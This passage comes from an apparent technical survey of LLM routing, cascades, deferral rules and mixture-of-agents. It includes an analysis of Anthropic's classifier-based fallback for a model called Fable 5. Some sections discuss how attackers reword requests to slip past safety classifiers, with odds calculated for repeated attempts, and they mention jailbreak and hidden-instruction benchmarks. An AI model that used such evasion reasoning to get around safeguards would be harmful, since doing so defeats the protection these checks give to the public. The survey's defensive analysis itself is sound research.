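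In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what it should flag and allow, and described many harmless uses in detail. It then updated the training data to match and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly stay with Fable, and the question about warfarin and ibuprofen probably would too. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

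Anthropic made further changes in later versions:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Flagged biology goes to | Flagged cybersecurity goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1: about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
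| 10 November | Fable 5.2: about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |

The November figures come from Anthropic's early testing, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks of all kinds fell by about 55 percent. Compounding the reductions would put biology fallbacks at about 9 percent of their launch level and cybersecurity fallbacks at about 16 percent. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the reductions on different products and at different times.

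Some of the reduction comes from a rule change rather than a better classifier. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, which is useful for defending a system as well as attacking it. Requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) or run penetration tests (trial attacks on a system) still go to Opus.

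Flagged requests end up with a model that Anthropic considers too weak in the relevant area to need the stricter classifier, which is not necessarily the best model after Fable. Opus 5.5 is newer and more capable than Opus 5, but it has its own biology classifier, which sends flagged requests to Opus 5. Opus 5 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

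### What happens during a fallback

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even if the user's message is harmless. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. In ChatGPT, the switch is temporary. Returning to Fable may trigger the classifiers again because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

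Developers who build on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback to Opus themselves, or flagged requests get a refusal. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), if the classifier fires partway through an answer, the user keeps the text Fable has already written and Opus continues from there. If a program runs several copies of Fable as separate agents, only the agent with the flagged request moves to Opus.

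### Why most fallbacks are false alarms

Even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the fallback | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| Answered by the main model | 5 | about 994,900 | about 994,905 |
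| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 fallbacks, or 1.9 percent, are dangerous requests. For half of the fallbacks to be dangerous, the classifier would have to flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, about a fiftieth of its current rate. Finding that nearly every fallback is a mistake therefore doesn't show that the classifier is bad. These figures are invented, and the share of dangerous requests among biology questions alone may well be higher.

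The same arithmetic makes a drop in fallbacks hard to interpret. If an update cuts false alarms by 85 percent, from 5,000 to 750, and the classifier still catches 95 dangerous requests, total fallbacks drop to 845. If the update also makes the classifier worse, so that it catches only 85, total fallbacks drop to 835. The totals are almost the same, but in the second case misses triple from 5 to 15. To measure misses, a developer has to test the classifier on requests already known to be dangerous. Anthropic says it checked that the August classifier still generally fired on harmful requests and on dual-use research, which has both helpful and harmful applications. It also says that the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, but it doesn't give a miss rate with either statement.

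In the example, 1.9 percent of the requests sent to the fallback model are dangerous, almost 190 times the share among all requests. The model's harm rate on ordinary traffic is therefore a poor measure of its safety as a fallback. Opus has its own safeguards and may block some of these requests, but it will answer others.

### What the two kinds of error cost

A false positive does little harm when the question is simple. In the first days after the launch, asking "What is protein?" sent a user to Opus 4.8, which can answer that question. Osmani, a software developer, lists other harmless requests that Fable passed to Opus, including "What is a cell?", a question about nicotine withdrawal and a calculator for clinical trial statistics. Passing on the calculator request is a more serious mistake, because a user with a long technical task may have chosen Fable for abilities that Opus lacks.

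*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the loss. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent if blocked questions counted as failures. A developer who hasn't set up a fallback faces this loss. The loss is smaller if Opus answers. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6 percent. The overall rate was 22.0 percent, which implies that the classifiers diverted roughly 15 percent of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the five-point gap doesn't reliably measure what users lost.

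These scores also show how a fallback can make an evaluation's results hard to interpret. A blocked task normally scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software therefore records which model produced each response (UK AISI, *Fallbacks*) and can stop a test when the classifier refuses.

False positives fall unevenly across users. A rate of 0.5 percent over all requests could mean that most people never see a fallback while a virologist sees one every few minutes. The founder of a routing company told Axios that some customers were trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). False positives can also cost users money, because Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those flagged for biology, and charges separately for the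 answer from Opus. It charges for the blocked requests to disrupt attacks on its safeguards.

Anthropic now lets vetted security teams and life scientists apply for versions with looser safeguards. This helps because it's often impossible to tell from the request alone whether it came from a vaccine researcher or someone building a weapon. With verification, the choice of model depends on who is asking as well as what they ask.

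A miss gives a malicious user the full help of the more capable model. Most misses will do no harm, since few people who ask a dangerous question could act on the answer, but the worst could be catastrophic. A determined attacker can also reword a request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, 14 rewordings would give the attacker a better than even chance. Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator who notices repeated blocks can close the account. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

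In the example, the classifier produces about 53 false alarms for every dangerous request it catches. Rerouting flagged requests is worthwhile if keeping one dangerous request away from the main model matters more than giving 53 users a somewhat worse answer. This is easy to justify for requests for help with a biological weapon. It's harder to justify for requests about frontier language model development, where many of the people asking are academics and the harm Anthropic fears is faster progress by its competitors.

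### Whether a risk router beats one safe model

An operator could skip the router and send every request to the safest model available. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026), an October preprint, tested whether routers do better. The main test used 44 models and 393 harmful requests, in seven categories, from HELM Safety, a public benchmark. Two language models had judged every response, and a response counted as harmful if either judged it harmful.

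The router used the text of a request to predict how likely each model was to respond harmfully, then chose the model with the lowest predicted harm. Bhatti and Vaddina tested it on whole categories of requests left out of its training. This distribution shift is demanding but reasonable, because a safety router is most useful against kinds of requests its developers didn't anticipate.

They compared the router with the single best model, as Li and colleagues did for ordinary routers. An operator has to pick that model from the training data, before seeing the new requests, whereas a researcher can pick whichever model had the best test results.

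Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 5 percent of the training requests and model B to 10 percent. On a new category of requests, A's harm rate rises to 30 percent and B's stays at 10 percent. A router that splits the new requests evenly between them has a harm rate of 20 percent. An operator without a router would have chosen A based on the training results, so the router cuts harm by a third. If a researcher who has seen the new results compares the same router with B, it seems to double the harm.

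Bhatti and Vaddina found this reversal at every pool size, measured by average harm rate on the held-out categories:

| Models in the pool | Best model picked with the test labels | Best model picked from training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The zero in the bottom row shows how unrealistic the hindsight comparison can be. The researchers divided the held-out requests into five batches and picked the best model separately for each batch. With 44 models to choose from, every batch had at least one model that gave no harmful answers, but not necessarily the same one. The safest single model over all 393 requests had a harm rate of 3.3 percent. No router can beat a harm rate of zero, so even a perfect one would show no improvement in this comparison.

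The router did better in the fair comparison, but not because it matched requests to models. In 82 to 91 percent of the trials with smaller pools, it sent every held-out request to the model an operator would have picked based on the training data. The median difference between the router and that operator's choice was zero. With all 44 models, the router used that model in three of the five batches.

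This happened because the researchers let the router adjust how much attention it paid to each request:

score = c × (predicted harm on this request) + (1 − c) × (model's average predicted harm)

When c is 1, the router relies entirely on its prediction for the request, while at 0 it gives every request the same scores and so always picks the same model. When the researchers tuned c on training categories, they nearly always got 0, so almost all of the router's average advantage came from choosing a different single model that happened to be safer on the new categories. An operator could get the same benefit by choosing one model in a better way.

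Routing did work when the test requests came from familiar categories. With the 393 requests divided at random, the router beat even the model picked with hindsight by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, usually by sending different requests to different models. Given one harmful and one harmless response from the same model, it also rated the harmful one as riskier about 86 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent on unfamiliar categories and 50 percent for guessing. A router tuned on last year's attacks may therefore do very well in tests but add almost nothing against a new kind of attack.

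The size of the hindsight advantage is less certain than its direction. With all 44 models, it was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either judge flagged it, but 1.2 points under one of the judges alone. Copyright requests, about a quarter of the set, also account for much of the effect in pools of two models. Bhatti and Vaddina looked for the advantage in seven safety datasets, and their preregistered test showed it clearly in three. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, picking the best model with hindsight made no difference with the full pool of 20 models, so the earlier finding that ordinary routers only modestly beat the best single model still holds.

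A router that chooses before the model starts work also can't react to what happens later. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in emails and web pages, even a perfect router would have lowered the harm rate by at most two percentage points. One reason is that the best model was already almost perfectly safe on that benchmark. The hidden instructions also arrive after the router has chosen, a limit that applies beyond AgentDojo. Fable's classifiers avoid this limit by checking what the model reads as it works.

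Harm rates don't count refusals of harmless requests, and the model with the lowest harm rate among the 44 refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. If the median model refused 10 of every 100 harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, this one would refuse about 16. Sending every request to this model would expose all users to those refusals, whereas a router would expose only the users whose requests it flagged.

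## Cascades and learning to defer: when a model's confidence decides

A cascade runs one model before deciding whether to run another, so it has more information than a router, which chooses from the request alone. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The small model gives each possible answer a probability, and the highest is its confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold, the user gets the small model's answer. Otherwise the next model runs, and so on until the last model, which has no threshold and always answers.

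Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the question is whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen. If the small model gives "no" a probability of 0.92, the user gets that answer. If it gives "no" 0.65 and "yes" 0.35, the question goes to the large model.

The operator pays for both models whenever the small one defers. If the small model costs 1 cent per question and the large one 5 cents, a cascade that defers 20 percent of questions costs 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 cents per question on average. If it defers more than 80 percent, it costs more than using the large model for every question.

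Confidence is harder to define when the answer is free text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalises long answers. A 100-token answer with a probability of 0.99 per token scores 0.37, while a ten-token answer at 0.95 per token scores 0.60, even though the model was less sure of each token. *FrugalGPT* and *AutoMix* avoid this by having a model grade the draft. Another method samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they mean the same thing. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this kind of check exposed fluent, confident fabrications. But it requires several runs per question, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still look certain.

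### Chow's rule

The oldest rule for setting the threshold comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct readings separately, and a rule he published in 1970 is now called Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives a form of it in which the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c for a rejection.

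Let p be the probability that the model's likeliest answer is correct. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, and rejecting costs c. Rejecting is therefore at least as good whenever 1 − p ≥ c, which gives the rule:

reject if p ≤ 1 − c

When c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. On 100 inputs where p is 0.7, answering gives a total loss of 30 and rejecting gives 20. Where p is 0.9, answering gives a loss of 10 and rejecting still gives 20. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold p is on, so it is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

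Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume that c, the penalty for rejecting an input, is below 0.5. With two possible answers, the more likely one is correct at least half the time, so the expected penalty for answering is at most 0.5, and rejecting would never be better if c were higher than that.

The derivation assumes that p is the true probability of being correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90 percent of the answers it gives with confidence 0.9 are right. If a model reports 0.9 on a group of inputs but gets only 75 percent of them right, then with c at 0.2 the rule accepts those answers at an expected loss of 0.25, when rejecting them would have limited the loss to 0.20. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class,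 which did better at classifying remote-sensing images. Similarly, an operator who knows that a model is overconfident only about medicine could raise the threshold for medical questions alone.

A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing which inputs to defer. For example, a model that reports 0.8 on every input and is right 80 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on the inputs it gets right as on those it gets wrong.

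The most common repair, temperature scaling, has a related limit. It divides all of a model's logits by one number, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. When there are only two possible answers, this never changes how inputs rank by confidence, so an operator who tunes the threshold would defer the same inputs with or without it. Temperature scaling makes it easier to choose a threshold in advance, but it can't repair a model that is more confident about its mistakes than about its correct answers.

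### The second model can be wrong too

Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejection. In a cascade, a rejected input goes to another model, and how much that helps depends on the input. Write p₁(x) for the probability that the small model is right on input x and p₂(x) for the large model's. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected cost of 1 − p₁(x). Deferring has an expected cost of 1 − p₂(x) + c, where c is now the extra cost of running the large model. Deferring is cheaper when

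p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that no other deferral rule has a lower expected cost. Suppose c is 0.10 and four questions arrive:

| Question | Small model right | Large model right | Gain from deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, but within the large model's ability | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Defer |
| Nearly impossible for both | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 | Keep |
| Outside the large model's speciality | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | Keep |
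| Fairly easy | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.14 | Defer |

No threshold on the small model's confidence produces these four choices. A threshold high enough to defer the fairly easy question would defer the other three as well. If the operator could defer only one question, a confidence rule would defer the nearly impossible one, where deferral gains almost nothing.

Confidence suffices when the large model adds more on inputs that the small model is more likely to get wrong. The simplest case is a large model that is equally reliable on every input. If p₂ is always 0.95, the rule becomes "defer if p₁ is below 0.95 − c", and if p₂ is always 1, it becomes Chow's rule. Confidence also works if the large model corrects half of the small model's errors at every level of difficulty, because the gain is then always half of 1 − p₁. Small departures from this pattern matter little, since a wrong deferral decision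 increases the expected loss only by the difference between the two options.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which confidence should fail, all with image classifiers. In the first, the small model had learned all the categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection, while the larger model had seen every dog picture but only a few percent of the rest. The confidence rule kept sending the larger model non-dog pictures that the small model was unsure about. In the second, the researchers gave random labels to pictures in some categories, so the rule deferred uselessly on pictures that neither model could get right. In the third, a test of distribution shift, they trained both models with 500 pictures of each common category and 50 of each rare one, then tested them on equal numbers. The larger model did better on the rare categories, but the small model's confidence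 didn't reliably show when to defer.

Running both models on every input would show which one to trust, but a cascade is meant to avoid doing that. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a tiny network to predict the gain using only the small model's probabilities. This can work because the full list of probabilities contains more information than the highest one. For example, the small model might give one picture 0.5 for spaniel and 0.4 for retriever, and another 0.5 for lorry and 0.4 for bus. Its confidence is the same for both, but only the first is probably a dog.

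The learned rule beat confidence in all three situations over a wide range of deferral rates. It gained little when both models had trained normally on all the categories. When the dog specialist had trained on 8 percent of the other pictures, its strengths were harder to predict, and one version of the rule overfit, doing well on its training data but not on new pictures.

### Training a model to defer

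So far both models have been fixed and only the rule for choosing between them could change. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes this from training the predictor and the rejection rule together. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, extended joint training to take account of whoever handles the rejected cases, and called the result learning to defer. For each training case, their loss is

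(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the second decision-maker's loss)

where s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. Earlier methods charged a constant amount in place of the second decision-maker's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that this is the special case in which the second decision-maker does equally well on every case.

Their example is a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and can pass difficult cases to a doctor. The model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would pass them to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For the same reason, it should defer less often on patients from a group the doctor is biased against.

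Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use a loss that counts only mistakes. It increases by 1 when the model answers wrongly, or when the model defers and the doctor is wrong. The best rule is then to defer when the doctor is at least as likely to be right as the model's most probable answer. This is the cascade rule with no penalty for deferring.

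A network can't easily learn from this loss directly. Training works by making small changes to the parameters and following the ones that reduce the loss. Most small changes leave every answer and every deferral as they were, so the number of mistakes stays the same and gives training no direction. When a decision does flip, the count jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimise. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and have the network divide its probability q among all of them:

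loss = −log q(correct answer) − m × log q(defer)

Here m is 1 if the doctor got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training pushes the network towards the correct answer in every case, and also towards "defer" when the doctor was right.

Suppose a certain kind of X-ray has two possible diagnoses. The likelier one is correct 70 percent of the time, and the doctor is right 90 percent of the time. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, or 0.37 and 0.16 for the diagnoses and 0.47 for deferring. Deferring has the highest probability, so the case goes to the doctor. If the doctor is right only 60 percent of the time, the likelier diagnosis gets 0.44 and deferring 0.38, so the model answers.

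Mozannar and Sontag prove that the surrogate is consistent, meaning that a network flexible enough to minimise it fully would follow the best rule. Training the two parts together matters most for real networks, which are more limited. In their example, a model that can only separate cases with a straight line has to diagnose two groups of patients. If the model is trained alone, its line has to cover both groups and probably fits neither. If the doctor diagnoses everyone in the larger group correctly, it is better to fit the line to the smaller group and defer the larger group to the doctor.

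If the doctor is away and a model trained this way has to answer everything, it performs worst on the larger group, whose cases it learned to pass to the doctor. The method also needs a record of the doctor's decisions on the training cases, and that record becomes outdated as the doctor's habits change. Many operators of language-model cascades rent their models from other companies and can't train them jointly, so their practical option is a learned rule on top of fixed models, like the one Jitkrittum and colleagues tested.

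### Mistakes that never reach the second model

However good the rule, a cascade's error has two parts. If the small model's answers stand on a share a of the inputs, then

total error = a × (error rate on accepted inputs) + (1 − a) × (error rate on deferred inputs)

Suppose the small model accepts 80 percent of inputs and errs on 4 percent of those, while the large model errs on 10 percent of the deferred ones. The cascade's total error rate is 3.2 + 2.0 = 5.2 percent. A large model that errs on 5 percent of the deferred inputs lowers the total to 4.2 percent, and a perfect one lowers it to 3.2 percent. Improving the large model cannot reduce it further, because the remaining errors are on inputs that the small model answered confidently and did not defer.

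A cascade can compare worse with the large model alone than it first appears. If the large model would err on 1 percent of the inputs that the small model accepted, its total error across all inputs would be 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8 percent. The cascade's error would be higher than that even if a perfect model replaced the large one.

Raising the threshold lowers the floor but increases the average cost. If the small model accepts only 60 percent of inputs and errs on 2 percent of those, the floor falls to 1.2 percent, but the large model runs twice as often. At the earlier prices, the average cost rises from 2 cents to 3.

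A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate on one kind of input. *NOMAD* (Colaco, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) presents a cascade that accepts a lightweight classifier's verdict only for classes where it performs nearly as well as the best model. The paper illustrates this with invented figures for four classes, which could be normal network traffic, denial-of-service attacks, phishing and malware. The lightweight classifier recognises 90 percent of normal traffic and 88 percent of malware, while the best model recognises 98 and 97 percent. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the cascade accepts the lightweight classifier's verdicts of "normal" and "malware".

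But the fast classifier also labels 10 percent of phishing as normal and another 10 percent as malware. The system accepts those labels as final too, so later models cannot raise the share of phishing recognised above 80 percent, although the best model alone recognises 96 percent. The per-class test missed this because it measured how much of the normal traffic the classifier recognises, not how often its "normal" labels are wrong. NOMAD therefore also checks the quality of a whole chain of models before using it, and runs the best model if no chain passes. In tests of conventional classifiers on eight datasets, NOMAD ran two to six times faster than the alternatives, with quality close to the best model's.

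Like other cascades, safety filters often have two stages because running a strong classifier on every request would take too much compute. A lighter classifier clears most requests as harmless and sends the rest to the stronger one, which decides whether to block them. The stronger classifier can correct the lighter one's false alarms but not its misses, so it makes sense to set the lighter one to flag generously.

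Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and the cheap classifier flags 98 of them along with 5 percent of the harmless requests, about 50,000. The strong classifier then catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests it receives and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the harmless ones. The system blocks 93 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the strong classifier costs 20 times as much to run as the cheap one, the two-stage system costs about a tenth as much as running the strong one on everything. It misses seven dangerous requests, five of which the strong classifier examined. Even a perfect strong classifier would miss the other two, because the cheap classifier didn't flag them.

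These figures are for ordinary traffic. The miss rate can be far higher than 2 percent on requests that an attacker has reworded to get past the lightweight classifier.

### A test with small and large guard models

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a cascade of this kind can choose which inputs to defer. It used two guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request or a response is harmful. Both came from Meta's Llama Guard 3 family, the small one with 1 billion parameters and the large one with 8 billion. In one example, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman* and gets an answer about the game. The small guard flagged the exchange as harmful, while the large one correctly passed it.

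The guards' F1 scores combine the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged, on a scale from 0 to 1. On WildGuardMix, a public test set, the small guard scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71. An oracle that switched to the large guard only where the small one was wrong and the large one right scored 0.81, and it used the large guard for 5.09 percent of the items.

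The oracle is an even more generous yardstick here than it was for routers. When two guards disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so the oracle errs only when both are wrong.

SafeRoute tries to find that 5 percent without knowing the correct answers. Lee and colleagues labelled each training item 1 if only the large guard got it right and 0 otherwise, and trained a small network to predict the label. The network reads the numbers that the small guard has computed at its last layer just before giving its verdict. They compared it with rules that defer when the small guard is uncertain. An F1 score for the deferrals themselves combines the share of deferrals that helped with the share of helpful deferrals that the rule made:

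| Deferral rule | Average F1 over six test sets | F1 on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard's uncertainty | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| SafeRoute | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The fall after temperature scaling comes from the threshold, so it isn't evidence against calibration. Every uncertainty rule deferred when the small guard's confidence was below about 89 percent. Temperature scaling can't change how the inputs rank by confidence, so it can only have changed how many fell below that threshold. Sending every item in WildGuardMix to the large guard would score 0.097, so the rescaled rule, which scored 0.105, was probably deferring nearly everything. A confidence rule with a tuned threshold might have come closer to SafeRoute.

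Lee and colleagues give a better reason for a learned rule, that even perfect calibration gives no information about what the large guard would get right. Their network became more accurate when they also gave it the large guard's internal numbers, but the system was then slower than running the large guard alone. Replacing the small guard's internal numbers with those of a separate text encoder made the network overfit badly. Lu and colleagues, however, found that simple text patterns worked as well as any encoder for ordinary routers. The results probably differ because an ordinary router can do fairly well by recognising the type of task, while SafeRoute has to predict when one particular model will make a mistake.

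A score of 0.50 still leaves many errors. If the two shares were equal, half of the deferrals would be unnecessary and half of the small guard's correctable mistakes would go uncorrected. Even so, the whole system was about as accurate as the large guard alone on most test sets, and it added less delay than the uncertainty rules.

Lee and colleagues trained SafeRoute only on WildGuardMix, so their results also give some evidence on distribution shift. SafeRoute's deferral score stayed between 0.50 and 0.57 on three datasets from other sources but fell to 0.35 on OpenAI's moderation data, where plain uncertainty scored 0.42. Among jailbreaks, SafeRoute used the large guard most for those that rely on persuasion and least for GCG, a well-known attack. Lee and colleagues suggest that the small guard had seen many GCG examples in training. A new attack may resemble neither kind, and Bhatti and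 Vaddina's safety router lost most of its ability to match requests to models when the categories were unfamiliar.

### What it costs to catch confident mistakes

One remedy is to recalibrate on the kind of input the system now receives. The operator needs fresh inputs with known correct answers, and measuring an error rate of about 4 percent to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,500 of them. An operator who wants that precision for each of ten languages needs 15,000, and has to repeat the work when the inputs change again. Automatic drift detection, which NOMAD uses, takes less work and can show that the mix of inputs has changed, but not that the model has become confidently wrong about inputs that look the same as before.

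Random audits can find mistakes among the answers the cascade accepts from the small model. The operator sends a small share of these answers to the large model or a person, regardless of the small model's confidence. In the cascade with the 3.2 percent floor, a million requests produce 800,000 accepted answers, of which 32,000 are wrong. Auditing 1 percent means checking 8,000 answers, and a perfect auditor would find about 320 mistakes. The audit would add $400 to the cascade's $20,000 running cost if the large model checks the answers at 5 cents each, or $16,000 if human reviewers check them at $2 each.

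The audit corrects few mistakes, lowering the floor only from 3.20 to about 3.17 percent, but it is useful for estimating the small model's error rate on accepted answers to within about half a percentage point. Records of deferred inputs can't provide this estimate because they contain none of the confident mistakes. But an audit by the large model will miss any mistake that both models make. Audits are also poor at finding rare catastrophic errors. If eight of the 800,000 accepted answers are catastrophic, a 1 percent audit has a 92 percent chance of missing all of them.

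Rare, serious failures are the best argument for deferring by stakes as well as confidence. If a wrong answer costs L instead of 1, the rule becomes

defer if (p₂(x) − p₁(x)) × L > c

Suppose a call to the large model costs 5 cents. For a meeting note, where a mistake wastes 50 cents of someone's time, deferring is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good result by more than 10 percentage points. For a question about warfarin, where a mistake might do $10,000 of damage, an increase of one in 200,000 is enough. In practice, every such question should go to the large model, however high the small model's confidence.

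Abbas and colleagues build this idea into a general measure of a deployed system. They take the value of its correct answers and subtract the costs of computation, retries, human review and expected damage. Some harms, such as a severe clinical error, have no sensible price, so they set a maximum probability for these, however much the system would save. If the limit is one severe error in 10,000 answers, a small model with a one in 1,000 chance of making one fails the test even though it is 99.9 percent reliable.

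They also warn against judging systems by cost per correct answer. Suppose each correct answer is worth $1. A system that gets 20 percent of requests right at 1 cent per request spends 5 cents per correct answer, while one that gets 90 percent right at 10 cents per request spends about 11. The second system spends more per correct answer but delivers a net value of 80 cents per request, compared with 19 for the first. A cascade that answers the easy requests and rejects the rest could look misleadingly good for the same reason.

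The framework is a proposal, and its benefit depends on estimates that are hard to make. The system has to identify the stakes before it can apply the rule, and a lightweight classifier that does this can be confidently wrong. For example, it may rate "What about naproxen?" as low-stakes if it doesn't account for the warfarin mentioned earlier. Deferring by stakes also gives reviewers more work and makes users wait longer. Abbas and colleagues point out that a system running close to its capacity may respond by shortening the context or switching off a checking step. An operator who relies on deferral for safety therefore has to pay for spare capacity that is idle most of the time.

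## Mixture of agents: one model writes an answer from many drafts

A cascade stops at the first draft that passes its test, but a mixture of agents always runs all of its models. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) mainly tests a 3-3-1 system, which has three proposers, three models in a second layer and one aggregator. The proposers receive only the user's question. For the warfarin question, the first might say to avoid ibuprofen because of the bleeding risk, the second might say a low dose for a few days is fine, and the third might suggest paracetamol and a call to the pharmacist. Software pastes these drafts into a prompt with the question and an instruction to combine them into one answer. Each second-layer model gets this prompt and writes a new draft. One may drop the advice about a low dose, while another keeps it and adds a warning. The software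 then pastes the new drafts into the same kind of prompt for the aggregator, which writes the only text the user sees. The aggregator never receives the first layer's drafts, so if all three second-layer models leave out the call to the pharmacist, that suggestion is lost unless the aggregator adds it independently.

That makes seven model runs. If the question has 30 tokens and each run writes 500, the seven runs write 3,500 tokens and read about 6,200, not counting the instructions. A single model would write 500 and read 30. Models in the same layer can run at the same time, but the user still waits for two rounds of drafting before the answer begins.

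### The original results

Wang and colleagues built their default system from six open models and tested it mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge based on GPT-4 compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-4 model. The score is adjusted because the judge tends to favour long answers. The system of thirteen runs won 65.1 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-4o and 51.3 percent for WizardLM, the best of the six models on its own.

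The mixture's lead depended partly on the benchmark's adjustment for length. Without that adjustment, the mixture won 59.8 percent of the time and WizardLM alone won 62.3 percent. On MT-Bench, another test with a GPT-4 judge, the mixture scored 9.25 out of 10, just behind GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. A judge's preference is also an indirect measure of accuracy.

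Most of the gain came from the first set of drafts. With one draft, the aggregator scored 47.8 percent. Six drafts from six models raised that to 61.3 percent, a gain of 13.5 points for five more runs. A second drafting layer raised it to 65.1 percent, a gain of 3.8 points for six more runs. Similarly, Feng and colleagues found that in routers that call several models in turn, extra rounds often added cost and redundant information.

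One reason for the smaller second gain may be that models start to write more similar answers once they read each other's work. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, measured this in systems where models debate or revise each other's solutions. The average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 before the exchange to 0.229 afterwards. They didn't test a second drafting layer, but models in that layer also read each other's drafts. *VeriMoA* (2025), which applies the design to writing code for computer chips, also warns that good solutions can be lost between layers through hallucination or weak aggregation.

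### What the aggregator does with the drafts

The aggregator receives only the text of the drafts, without the probabilities behind it. One proposer may have assigned a 55 percent probability to ibuprofen being dangerous here and another 99 percent, but if both wrote "avoid ibuprofen", their drafts look the same. An operator who trusts one proposer more than the others can only say so in the prompt. The guarantees of a linear pool don't apply, so the final answer can contain a mistake that appears in none of the drafts, or correct one that appears in all of them.

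The aggregator does sometimes merge drafts. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user wants to talk about "Smooth", which the user calls a song by Rob Thomas. The aggregator took a description of the music from one draft, the collaboration with Carlos Santana from another, and the song's twelve weeks at the top of the US chart from a third. The judge scored the merged answer 0.99 out of 1, but it had given the draft with the chart history the same score, so returning that draft unchanged would have scored just as well. In a second example, none of the drafts scored well, and the merged answer got 0.33.

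At other times the aggregator mostly copies one draft. Ann and colleagues used optimisation problems that a program can score, and on five of seven tasks the aggregator copied the best draft at least 80 percent of the time. Their aggregator could see each draft's score, so copying the top one was an easy and sensible strategy. However, *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues in which combined answers were also often copies of one input.

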